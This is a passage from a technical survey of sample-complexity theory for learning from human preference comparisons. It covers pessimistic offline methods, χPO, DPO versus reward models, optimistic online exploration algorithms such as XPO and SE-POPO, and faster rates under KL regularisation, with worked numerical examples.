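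This example depends on the number of informative comparisons staying at one while the dataset grows. If the pairs came from a fixed distribution, the rare pair would keep appearing as the dataset grew. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, in that case, the expected loss from always giving the top-scoring response falls exponentially with n if the responses come from the reference policy and the class of reward models stays fixed.

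The two results are compatible because the rate of exponential decay depends on the problem. Suppose a learner picks between two responses by majority vote. If the better response wins 73% of comparisons, the bound on the probability of error falls by a factor of e every 8 comparisons. If the reward gap is only 0.01, the same reduction takes 80,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues let the problem get harder as the dataset grows, whereas the exponential result holds the problem fixed. Zhu and colleagues' warning is more useful to a developer, who has one dataset of a fixed size in which some kinds of response will be rare.

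### Pessimism

The repair is to score each policy by the lowest value that the data still allow. The lemma supplies a confidence set, an ellipsoid of weights around θ̂ that contains the true weights with high probability. Write φ̄ for the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v for any fixed reference vector, which the learner can subtract because only differences in reward matter. The pessimistic value is

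θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − w · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where w is the right-hand side of the lemma. The second term is large when the policy's responses point in directions that the pairs seldom tested.

In the example, setting v = 0, the features of response 3, makes the factor that multiplies w about 1 for response 4 and about √n for responses 1 and 2. Since w shrinks as 1/√n, the penalty on response 4 shrinks to zero as n grows, while the penalty on responses 1 and 2 stays constant and large. The learner chooses response 4 or, if n is small, response 3, for a loss of only 0.1.

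Response 4 never appears in the dataset, but the data still cover it because the difference in features between responses 4 and 3 equals the difference between responses 1 and 2, a pair the labellers compared n − 1 times. Coverage is measured over directions in feature space, so a good response can be well covered even if no labeller has seen it.

The general guarantee follows in three steps. The true weights lie in the confidence set, so the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic value. That pessimistic value is at least as high as the one for the best policy, or the learner would have chosen the best policy. The shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its own pessimistic value, which is no more than

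2w · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄\* − v)‖,

where φ̄\* belongs to the best policy. Nothing in this expression depends on how well the data cover any other policy, so this is a form of single-policy concentrability. The same argument works with any comparison policy in place of the best one.

Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ is the coverage factor for the best policy. Kim and colleagues prove a related lower bound for every method, including DPO, that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference policy. A better method or analysis therefore could not improve the dependence on d and n by much, though the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues does not contain the factor 1/γ.

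That factor is very large in the four-response example, where γ is about 0.0035. With C = 1 and 95% confidence, the pessimistic learner would need about 50 million comparisons to move from response 3 to response 4, whereas an ordinary significance test could tell the two apart after about 1,600. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, which used 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the pessimistic policy's shortfall did shrink, while the maximising policy continued to perform badly. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) addresses the width directly by building its uncertainty sets for reward gaps with conformal prediction, which sets their size from observed errors. It then uses these sets in a pessimistic version of DPO.

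The theorem describes the classic pipeline, except that the network's features stay frozen and an exact pessimistic optimisation replaces reinforcement learning. Developers skip the pessimistic optimisation and run PPO on a single fitted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid, because the learner would otherwise have to compute a confidence set for the reward and then solve a worst-case optimisation problem over it. Its own method uses ratings of the responses as well as comparisons, and needs coverage of only a single policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty already has some of the same effect as pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

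### Why the KL penalty is a weak substitute

Huang and colleagues argue that it does too little. To see why, let e be the reward model's error on a response. The average error under a policy π satisfies

E_π|e| ≤ √(C_π) · √(E_π₀[e²]),

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π. The last factor is what the comparisons control, because the labelled responses came from π₀. So √C_π is the exchange rate between accuracy on the dataset and accuracy on the policy's own responses. To be pessimistic in the right way, a penalty should grow with C_π, and the KL divergence can stay small when C_π is enormous.

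Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives 1 to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.001. At β = 0.05, however, the KL-regularised optimum produces this response 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence is about 13.8, so the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the apparent gain in reward. C_π is about a million, and multiplying the error of 0.001 by its square root, about 1,000, gives an error of 1.

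Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which equals (C_π − 1)/2, to the KL penalty. For the policy in the example, this divergence is about 500,000, which is too large for any gain in reward to offset. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives the response about once in 55,000 samples, which is 18 times as often as the reference policy but still harmless. In general, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/β), where R is the range of rewards. The combined penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β.

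The change to DPO fits on one line. Write z for π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), with z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the other, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(β log z⁺ − β log z⁻). The new method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z:

−log σ( β(z⁺ + log z⁺) − β(z⁻ + log z⁻) ).

It also clips the difference inside σ to twice the range of rewards. The logarithm is still needed because, under a pure χ² penalty, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula that lets DPO do without a reward model then no longer holds. For large z the new term dominates, so a large reward gap corresponds to a modest change in probability. At β = 0.05, a reward 1 higher than that of ordinary responses requires a ratio of about 18, compared with 485 million under DPO.

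For a finite policy class Π and a well-chosen β, χPO falls short of any comparison policy π\* by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C_π\* · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V limits the reward gaps that policies in the class can imply. The shortfall is in true reward, without a penalty. Guarantees for DPO instead contain the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. This is not just slack in the analysis. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which χPO has an error of order 1/√n and DPO, even with its best β, has one of order 1/log n. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons give 0.001 against 0.07, and halving DPO's error means squaring the number of comparisons.

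The cause is a trade-off in choosing β. A response with a probability of about 1/n appears in the data only once or twice and can win by luck. The KL penalty keeps the policy away from it only if e^(1/β) is not much larger than n, which requires β to be at least on the order of 1/log n. But a penalty that strong also limits how far the policy can shift towards responses that are truly better, causing a loss of about β. Huang and colleagues show that adding the SFT loss to DPO, a popular remedy, fails on the same construction, and that earlier guarantees for it rely on a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

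χPO's guarantee has costs of its own. The best β depends on C_π\*, which the developer doesn't know. A default choice works for every comparison policy at once, but the bound then grows with C_π\* instead of its square root. And χPO treats a lucky bad response and a rare good one alike. If the once-in-a-million response really had a reward of 1, χPO at β = 0.05 would still leave it at one in 55,000. One or two labels cannot separate these cases, so some conservatism is unavoidable without new data.

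The exponential factor is also a serious weakness. It multiplies the number of comparisons needed by e^(4R), which is 55 for R = 1 and about 163,000 for R = 3. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reduces the factor to e^R, or 20 for R = 3, with a DPO variant called PEPO that also needs only single-policy coverage. However, PEPO's bound includes a factor of the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, so it isn't useful for text. The paper cites a conjecture that offline learning cannot avoid an exponential dependence on the reward range.

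The χPO theorem covers DPO with an extra term, trained by exactly minimising the loss on a fixed dataset whose responses came from the reference policy π₀. The guarantee does not apply to ordinary DPO, which lacks that term. Developers who use a public dataset also break the assumption that the responses shown to labellers came from π₀.

### Sampling without new labels

DPO can also shift probability towards responses outside the dataset, a problem that the classic pipeline partly avoids. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes this difference to how each method applies the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning applies it to responses drawn from the current policy. DPO evaluates probabilities only on responses in the dataset, so nothing penalises the shift.

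The argument uses three responses, and the reference policy can produce only the first two. An altered policy is made from the optimal policy π\* by multiplying the probabilities of those two responses by e^(−a/β) and giving the leftover probability to the third. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, which this change doesn't affect, so the altered policy has the same loss as π\*, even with infinitely many labels. With a = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets a probability of 9.5%. Its reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is −∞.

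A language model gives every response some positive probability, so the infinity is an artefact. If the reference policy gave the third response once in a million samples, the 9.5% would add about 0.11 to the penalty, and the real harm would depend on how bad the response is. The ambiguity still matters in practice because a finite dataset contains almost none of the possible texts.

Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall in J under global coverage, which requires π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) to stay below some number C_glo for every policy and every response. If DPO's implied reward has mean squared error ε on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall is at most of order C_glo·√ε. For the classic pipeline, they need this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of π₀. This is enough because the trained policy scores at least as well as π₀ on the fitted objective, where π₀ incurs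 no KL penalty. If the fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy can gain at most 2R′ in reward over π₀, so its KL divergence from π₀ is at most 2R′/β.

This separation is real, but the result for the classic pipeline is weaker than it sounds. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within that limit can make a response e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely as it is under π₀. Song and colleagues note that the local coverage number can be exponentially large. They also conjecture that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for the classic pipeline, because a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism, which is the reason Huang and colleagues give.

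The separation also depends on which policies DPO may choose. Huang and colleagues note that if DPO could choose only policies of the form π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, with r from a class of bounded rewards, it would fit the same reward model and return the same optimal policy as the two-stage method. A neural network trained with DPO is not restricted in this way. Song and colleagues approximate the restriction with HyPO, which adds an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh samples from the current policy. These samples take extra computation but need no labels. PPO also includes a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples, but it only approximates the exact optimum that the theorem assumes.

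Moving probability to unseen responses is the right outcome if the features describe the reward correctly, but harmful otherwise. In another of their examples, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose labellers compare only the first two, and the second has a reward higher by β. Under a linear reward model, the third response's reward is higher by another β, so the fitted policy gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data have become less likely, including the preferred one. Researchers have seen this pattern in real DPO runs and found it puzzling.

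### Reward models against DPO when the dimensions differ

Even with good coverage, the two methods may need different numbers of comparisons. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compare them in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* for a linear reward with d_R features and a log-linear policy with d_P features. In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is linear in the policy's features up to a normalising constant. They give a shortfall in J of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βn) for DPO, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on coverage and the reward range.

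Suppose the reward has 100 features and the policy has 10,000. With β = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the formulas give the following values. The last column shows DPO with a 100-feature policy.

| Comparisons | Two-stage, d_R = 100 | DPO, d_P = 10,000 | DPO, d_P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

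Taken literally, the table implies that the reward model is better up to 100 million comparisons if the policy has the larger dimension, and that DPO is better beyond 10,000 if the dimensions are equal. The second conclusion is doubtful because the two methods return the same policy when the policy class is exactly the one the reward class induces, so DPO cannot be ten times better at a million comparisons.

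The difference comes from the analysis. The shortfall in J is β·KL(π ‖ π\*), which for small errors in the reward is about the squared error divided by 2β. A reward error of √(d_R/n) therefore reduces J by only about d_R/(βn), which has the same form as DPO's rate. More recent analyses prove sample complexities of order 1/ε for this offline problem. With this correction, the two-stage method still needs fewer comparisons than DPO, by a factor equal to the ratio of the dimensions. That factor is about 100 in this example, because DPO's class includes many policies that no linear reward would produce.

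The ratio is the same when performance is measured by expected reward without the penalty. DPO's error contains 1/β, so β cannot go to zero. Nika and colleagues set β near √(d_P/n) and get an error of order √(d_P/n), plus a term from the penalty. DPO then needs a million comparisons for an error of 0.1, while the reward model, which can in theory use β = 0, needs 10,000.

That last possibility depends on coverage, because both bounds contain a factor that measures how well the pairs cover every direction in feature space, including directions the best policy never uses. In the four-response example, this factor is about √n for the reward model, which cancels the 1/√n and leaves an error that never shrinks. Nika and colleagues say they compare the existing methods as they are and do not try to fix poor coverage. If the true reward is not linear, both bounds have an additional error term.

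They also analyse optimisation, which most of these theorems assume an oracle performs. For DPO with log-linear policies, the squared error in the weights after t steps of gradient descent is at most of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With n = 1,000,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the bound halves only every 6.9 million steps, each of which uses the whole dataset. When fitting the linear reward model, the bound halves about every 690,000 steps. These rates assume fixed features, but the features change when PPO or DPO fine-tunes a whole network.

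## Guarantees for collecting comparisons with deliberate exploration

An online learner chooses which pairs the labellers see next, so it can fill gaps in a poor dataset. In the earlier example with four responses, one unlucky label made response 1 look best. An online learner would start giving response 1 and could compare it with response 3. Response 1 wins that comparison only 29% of the time, so its chance of winning at least half of 30 comparisons is about 1%.

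A learner that follows its current estimates corrects overestimates, because it keeps trying the responses it overrates, but it may never correct an underestimate. Optimism addresses this by having the learner act on the highest reward consistent with the data. The learner then either gets a good response or collects labels showing that its estimate was too high.

Comparison labels determine only differences in reward, so "the highest reward that the data allow" has no meaning until the learner fixes a baseline. The learner must also choose a second response to compare with the one it wants to test, and a bad choice can make the labels almost uninformative. The main online algorithms differ mostly in how they make these two choices.

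### A second policy that explores

Xiong and colleagues leave the exploring to the opponent. They assume a reward that is linear in d features. The main policy gets no exploration bonus. The second policy, which they call the enhancer, maximises

w · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄₂ − φ̄₁)‖,

where φ̄₁ and φ̄₂ are the average feature vectors of the two policies' responses and w is the width of the confidence set. Σ is now the sum of u·uᵀ over all pairs so far, instead of the average, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The expression measures how uncertain the learner is about the difference in reward between the two policies. The enhancer must also keep β·KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) below this uncertainty, so it can move away from the main policy only as far as the information justifies.

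The regret bound follows from a chain of inequalities. The main policy is optimal for the fitted reward, so it can fall short of π\* only if the fitted reward is wrong about the difference between the two policies. The shortfall is therefore at most the uncertainty about that difference. With high probability, π\* satisfies the enhancer's constraint, and the enhancer maximises the uncertainty, so the shortfall is at most the uncertainty of the pair that the labellers compare. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction it tested, so over T rounds the squares of ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄₂ − φ̄₁)‖, capped at 1, add up to at most about d·log T. The values themselves therefore add up to at most about √(T·d·log T).

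Multiplying by w, which is about √d/γ, gives a regret of order d√T/γ up to logarithms, where γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward gap. The same theorem bounds the average shortfall of both policies, because the constraint lets the enhancer move far from the other policy only when doing so yields enough information. Bounding both matters when the labellers are also users.

A batched version needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, with no condition on the reference policy or existing data. With d = 100, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this is 25 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. The pessimistic offline bound has the same order when the dataset covers all d directions equally, and the online learner in effect collects such a dataset itself.

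The uncertainty that the enhancer maximises has no known formula for neural networks, so developers use substitutes. Xiong and colleagues report that the Claude team paired models from different training steps, and that the Llama 2 team also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-n sampling, whose KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. The theorem doesn't cover these substitutes because they may be less informative than a comparison with π\*.

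### Optimism inside the DPO loss

XPO does without confidence sets. In each round, Xie and colleagues draw one response from the current policy and its opponent ỹ from the reference policy. They then choose the next policy to minimise

(DPO loss summed over all pairs so far) + α · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ).

The new term pushes down the probability of the reference policy's responses. This is a form of optimism, although it looks like a simple diversity bonus. By the earlier formula, every candidate policy π implies a reward of β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + V_π(x), where V_π(x), previously written β log Z(x), is the highest value of J achievable under this reward. If we fix the free constant so that the implied reward averages zero over the reference policy's responses ỹ, then V_π(x) is −β times the average of log(π(ỹ|x)/π₀(ỹ|x)), so a lower log π(ỹ|x) means a higher V_π(x). The bonus therefore favours policies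 whose implied rewards allow the highest value of J relative to the reference policy's average reward, while the DPO loss penalises implied rewards that contradict the labels.

Suppose XPO starts from the earlier SFT model, which gave the good response with probability 1 in 10,000, and chooses among the policies induced by rewards between 0 and 1, with β = 0.1. The first pair almost certainly consists of two bad responses, so the DPO loss is the same for every candidate policy and the bonus alone determines which one XPO selects. That policy has an implied reward gap of 1 and gives the good response 69% of the time. If the rare response were worse than the common one, this choice would be a mistake, but a few labels would correct it.

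For a well-chosen α, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds falls short of the optimal J by at most a constant times

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

where R is the range of rewards, V limits the size of β log(π/π₀), and C_cov is the coverability. Unlike the requirement for online DPO, this bound has no factor exponential in 1/β.

For a single prompt, coverability (C_cov) equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate policy gives to that response. It is at most 2 when there are only two possible responses, however rare the good one is under the reference policy, but it reaches a million for a million policies that each always give their own distinct response. XPO's guarantee therefore no longer depends on what the reference policy covers, but on how many different responses the candidate policies might produce. A flexible language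 model can learn to produce almost any text, so the sum is enormous unless something else restricts the class. The best α also depends on C_cov, which the developer does not know.

Two other groups released similar algorithms in the same week of May 2024. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPO, which adds the best achievable value to the likelihood when fitting the reward. Reversing the sign of this term turns optimism into pessimism, so the method also works on a fixed dataset. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduces SELM, which adds an optimism term to the reward fitting and rewrites the two-level problem as a single loss on the policy. Xie and colleagues point out that SELM came without a sample complexity bound, and that VPO's bound covers only linear contextual bandits and depends exponentially on the KL weight. XPO's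 guarantee allows general policy classes and covers token-by-token generation.

### When the outcome is nearly certain

The factor e^(2R) in XPO's error multiplies the number of comparisons the bound requires by e^(4R), as it does for χPO. If labellers prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 99% of the time, the reward gap is 4.6, and with R equal to that gap, e^(4R) is about 96 million. With V = R, a coverability of 3, a million candidate policies and ε = 0.1, the bound requires about 900,000 comparisons for R = 1 and 24 billion for R = 3, ignoring constants and powers of log T.

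Such numbers partly reflect a real difficulty. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 8 and 10, and the learner compares each of the two good responses with the bad one. The good responses win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons each, there is a 68% chance that neither has lost, in which case the labels contain no evidence about which is better. If the learner compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, and a majority vote over nine comparisons identifies it with probability 99.8%.

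*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor to this effect. Earlier proofs bound the error in win probabilities and convert it into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of σ. At a reward gap of 10 the slope is 0.000045, so an error of 0.00001 in the win probability becomes an error of about 0.2 in reward. A fixed, weak opponent such as the reference policy makes this worse over time, because the learner's responses soon win nearly every comparison and the labels stop being useful.

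### Replacing the opponent

Chen and colleagues propose SE-POPO, an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the opponent policy with a better one. Its inner routine, POPO, resembles XPO with a fixed opponent, but its bonus favours candidates that imply a high win rate against that opponent rather than a high reward. After T rounds, the total shortfall in win rate is at most of order √(dT), up to logarithms, plus βT·C_KL, where C_KL is the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference policy. C_KL grows only logarithmically as the reference policy's coverage worsens. For example, it is 9.2 if the reward-maximising policy always gives a response that the reference policy produces once in 10,000 samples.

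The algorithm still has to turn win rates into rewards. Let y\* be the best response, y the learner's and y′ the opponent's. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 better than y′ in reward, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The conversion therefore introduces a factor of order R, and no exponential factor, as long as the learner isn't far ahead of its opponent. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, y wins at most 73% of the time, so a much better response can still have a much higher win rate against y′.

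The first opponent is the reference policy, which may be very poor. POPO still finds a policy that clearly beats it, so the new policy's reward is higher by at least a constant. That policy becomes the opponent for the next run of POPO. About R runs are enough to make the opponent nearly optimal, and comparisons with it can then separate good responses from the best ones.

The resulting sample complexity is of order d·R⁷·log N/ε² for N candidate reward functions. The R⁷ factor is large, but much smaller than the exponential factor.

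| Reward range R | Win rate at a gap of R | e^(4R) | R⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 163,000 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 485 million | 78,125 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.4 × 10^17 | 10 million |

Xie and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, had called the exponential dependence intrinsic. SE-POPO shows that a learner can avoid it by choosing its opponents. This doesn't settle the conjecture about offline learning, where the dataset fixes the opponents in advance. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measures regret in win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

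The theorem covers a narrower setting than XPO's. It assumes that the win probability is linear in d features of the prompt and both responses, which is an awkward fit for the Bradley–Terry model, where win probabilities depend on rewards through the nonlinear function σ. Giving each pair of responses its own feature always satisfies the assumption, but d then grows with the square of the number of responses. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general complexity measure. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so its guarantee is for expected reward without the penalty. For language models, Chen and colleagues use a simpler bonus that avoids drawing fresh samples during each update, and prove that the regret bound still holds with a larger KL term.

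### Optimism about the wrong pairs

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) argues that VPO, XPO and SELM can all collect comparisons of the wrong pairs, and proves a lower bound for each of the two ways of sampling.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy but measures optimism relative to a fixed baseline policy. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the reference policy gives each with probability one third, and the baseline policy mostly gives the good one. The first pair misses the good response with probability 4/9. If it does, the labels contain no information about that response, and the learner's most optimistic estimate is that the good response, which the baseline favours, is worthless and at least one of the others is excellent. The next policy then gives the good response with probability below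 e^(−R/β), so the next pair probably misses it too, and the process repeats.

With probability at least 16%, every policy from the second round up to round ½·e^(R/β) has a J at least ½ below the best. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The learner keeps comparing the other two responses with each other, even though it is uncertain about how the good response compares with them. Poor coverage is not the cause, since sampling both responses from the reference policy would put the good response into 56% of pairs.

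XPO and SELM avoid this particular problem by drawing the opponent from the reference policy, which is also their baseline. Li and Yan's second example has three responses with rewards 0, R − 2 and R. The reference policy produces each of the two good responses with probability 1/κ and the bad one otherwise. Setting R = 10 and κ = 10,000 gives the earlier rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and nearly every opponent is the bad response. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's responses win every comparison for the first 10,000 rounds, and it assigns both good responses the maximum reward and cannot tell them apart.

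The shortfall in the theorem is only 0.01 per round, but at β = 0.1 a policy that splits evenly between the two good responses loses about 0.93. The result is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which has a factor of e^(2R), or 485 million at R = 10. It also shows that part of this weakness comes from the sampling scheme itself.

Another objection is that some of these bonuses don't produce optimism. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under a KL penalty the VPO and SELM bonus leaves the set of possible policies unchanged. They write the bonus as the best achievable J for the fitted reward. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the bonus without changing any win probability or policy, so the bonus cannot affect which policy the learner chooses.

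The lemma is convincing for the bonus in that form. However, Li and Yan's version of VPO subtracts the baseline policy's average reward, which removes the free constant. The bonus then becomes −β times the baseline's average of log(π/π₀), which depends on the policy and matches XPO's bonus when the baseline is the reference policy. The lemma is a good reason to subtract a baseline, but it does not apply to algorithms that already do so.

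Li and Yan's own algorithm uses the current policy as the baseline for the next update. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner, as in SE-POPO. The learner also compares the policies whose difference it was uncertain about. For a problem with A possible responses, the regret is at most of order

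τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in A, R and log T. The constants τ and κ describe how badly the reference policy disagrees with the labellers. Whenever labellers prefer one response to another with odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy makes the preferred response at most κ times rarer than the other. With κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, κ^β is only 2.5, whereas the lower bound for a reference-policy opponent grows in proportion to κ until it reaches the limit set by e^R.

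### The price of polynomial constants

In this exponent, β is the KL weight itself. Its size is meaningful because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the unit of reward, with a gap of 1 meaning a 73% chance of winning. Doubling β and every reward would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it would change these win probabilities. The slower growth in T therefore comes with a definite penalty. The next table sets all constants to 1.

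| KL weight β | Exponent of T | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds | Comparisons for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1,070 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 1,390 | 15,800 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The number of comparisons is larger than under √T regret by a factor of (1/ε)^β. This factor is small at the β values of 0.01 and 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT, and far smaller than a factor exponential in R/β.

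Li and Yan conjecture that an algorithm can remove the exponential factors only by accepting a slower rate in T, with an exponent that depends on β. Their intuition is that a strong pull towards the reference policy slows the learner down. At large β, however, their bound is not the best available. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) prove that regret can be logarithmic in T without an exploration bonus, apart from any growth in the complexity measure. For rewards between 0 and 1, both bounds contain the factor e^(2/β)/β, which is 7.4 at β = 1 but about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The logarithmic bounds are therefore useful at large β, and Li and Yan's at small β. The conjecture remains open because it concerns a guarantee without exponential factors for every β and R.

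The dependence on A is a much more serious limitation. At β = 0, the regret contains a term of order A²R√T. With only 1,000 possible responses, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, this requires about 10^14 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The analysis has no prompts and no features that let the learner generalise between responses, so for text the result is mainly useful for choosing an opponent.

### Joining old comparisons with new ones

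Developers usually have some comparisons before they collect more. The Llama 2 team, for example, added about 1.4 million new comparisons to its 1.5 million old ones. Xiong and colleagues' simpler option, which uses the reference policy as the opponent, suits this case, but its guarantee holds only if the old data cover the difference between the reference policy and the best one.

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes that condition. Its algorithm, HPO, runs XPO but adds m old pairs, drawn at random with replacement, to the loss at every update. The old pairs help rule out policies with wrong implied rewards, which leaves fewer for exploration to rule out.

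For linear problems with d features, they express the saving through d_hyb, the number of directions in feature space that the old data cover poorly. A direction counts as poorly covered if the mean squared feature difference along it is below about 1/T. With m of order T, the shortfall after T new comparisons is at most of order

R · e^(2R) · √(d · d_hyb / T),

ignoring logarithms. If d = 100 and the old data leave 10 directions uncovered, HPO needs a tenth as many new comparisons as when they leave all 100 uncovered. The old data can help even if they contain no good responses, because bad responses can also reveal the weights of the features.

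Bose and colleagues do not prove that √(d·d_hyb/T) is the best a hybrid learner can achieve, although they describe their bound as optimal, with matching lower bounds. Their lower bounds apply to learners that use only old comparisons or only new ones. For any such algorithm, there is a problem on which the shortfall after n comparisons is at least of order d/√n (for old comparisons, once n is at least d²). HPO's bound has the same order in d and T when d_hyb = d, and a smaller order when d_hyb is much smaller than d.

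The claim that HPO beats both lower bounds also depends on treating R as a constant. If R = 1, d = 100 and all other constants are 1, the factor e^(2R) is about 7.4, so HPO's bound is below d/√T only if d_hyb is 1. Comparing HPO with XPO is fairer because both upper bounds contain that factor.

Drawing old pairs with replacement is also a problem because repeating a label does not make it more reliable. In the four-response example with 1,000 old pairs, T = 10,000 and m = 10,000, the single comparison of responses 2 and 3 puts the first feature above the 1/T threshold, so this direction counts as covered. That comparison's label would appear about ten times in each update, even if it was unlucky. New comparisons can outweigh the copies, but the guarantee is more convincing when the old dataset has at least m pairs, as it would in the Llama 2 project if m were close to the number of new comparisons.

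## Faster rates from KL regularisation without exploration bonuses

Most of the bounds so far shrink as 1/√n or 1/√T. Many of them measure J, which includes the KL penalty, but their proofs make little use of the penalty. Newer proofs use it to show that a learner can approach the best value of J much faster and, if β is large enough, without an exploration bonus.

### From reward error to loss

Let r̂ be the learner's estimate of the reward and Δ = r̂ − r its error. The learner uses the policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂ under the KL penalty. By the earlier formula, the loss in J is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). To see how the loss depends on Δ, we can introduce the error gradually. For s between 0 and 1, let q_s be the optimal policy for the reward r + sΔ, so that s = 0 gives π\* and s = 1 gives π̂. For a single prompt, differentiating the loss gives

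d/ds [β · KL(q_s ‖ π\*)] = (s/β) · Var(Δ),

where the variance is over responses drawn from q_s. The slope is zero at s = 0 and grows roughly in proportion to s, so for small errors the total loss is about Var(Δ)/(2β). The variance appears because adding the same amount to every reward changes no policy.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved a version for errors of any size. The loss is at most (1/β)·E_q[Δ²], where q is the optimal policy for some reward between r and r̂.

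For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, β = 1 and the true reward gap is 0.2. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability 0.550. If the learner estimates the gap as 0.3, an error of 0.1, it gives that response with probability 0.574 and loses 0.0012 in J. If it estimates 0.25, half the error, the probability is 0.562 and the loss is 0.0003, a quarter as large.

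Without the KL penalty, the learner always gives the response with the higher estimated reward. If the estimates rank two responses in the wrong order, it loses the full difference between their rewards; otherwise it loses nothing. An error of 0.1 can reverse two responses whose rewards differ by just under 0.1, so the worst-case loss is proportional to the error rather than to its square.

The quadratic bound Δ²/β improves on the ordinary linear bound only when the error Δ is smaller than about β, since Δ²/β exceeds Δ for larger errors.

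### From 1/ε² to 1/ε comparisons

With N candidate reward functions, n comparisons bring the mean squared error down to order (log N)/n. If the shortfall is proportional to the error, reducing it to ε takes about (log N)/ε² comparisons. If it is proportional to the squared error divided by β, about (log N)/(βε) comparisons are enough. At β = 0.1, ignoring the log N factor, both formulas give 100 comparisons for ε = 0.1. For ε = 0.01 the second formula gives 1,000 instead of 10,000, and for ε = 0.001 it gives 10,000 instead of a million.

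Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. When β is below 1/4 and ε is below 1/256, every algorithm has some problem on which it needs at least a constant times the smaller of the two formulas in samples. The 1/ε rate therefore applies only when ε is below about β, so it doesn't help a developer who accepts a larger shortfall.

There is still a gap in this argument. The squared error has to be small on the responses that policies near π\* give, while the labellers may have compared quite different ones. Zhao and colleagues (2024) close the gap by collecting comparisons in two stages:

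- In the first stage, labellers compare responses from the reference policy, about D²/β² pairs in all. This brings the error on every single response below β, apart from a constant for each prompt.
- In the second stage, the learner computes the optimal policy for that estimate, collects about 1/(βε) pairs from it, and refits the reward to everything.

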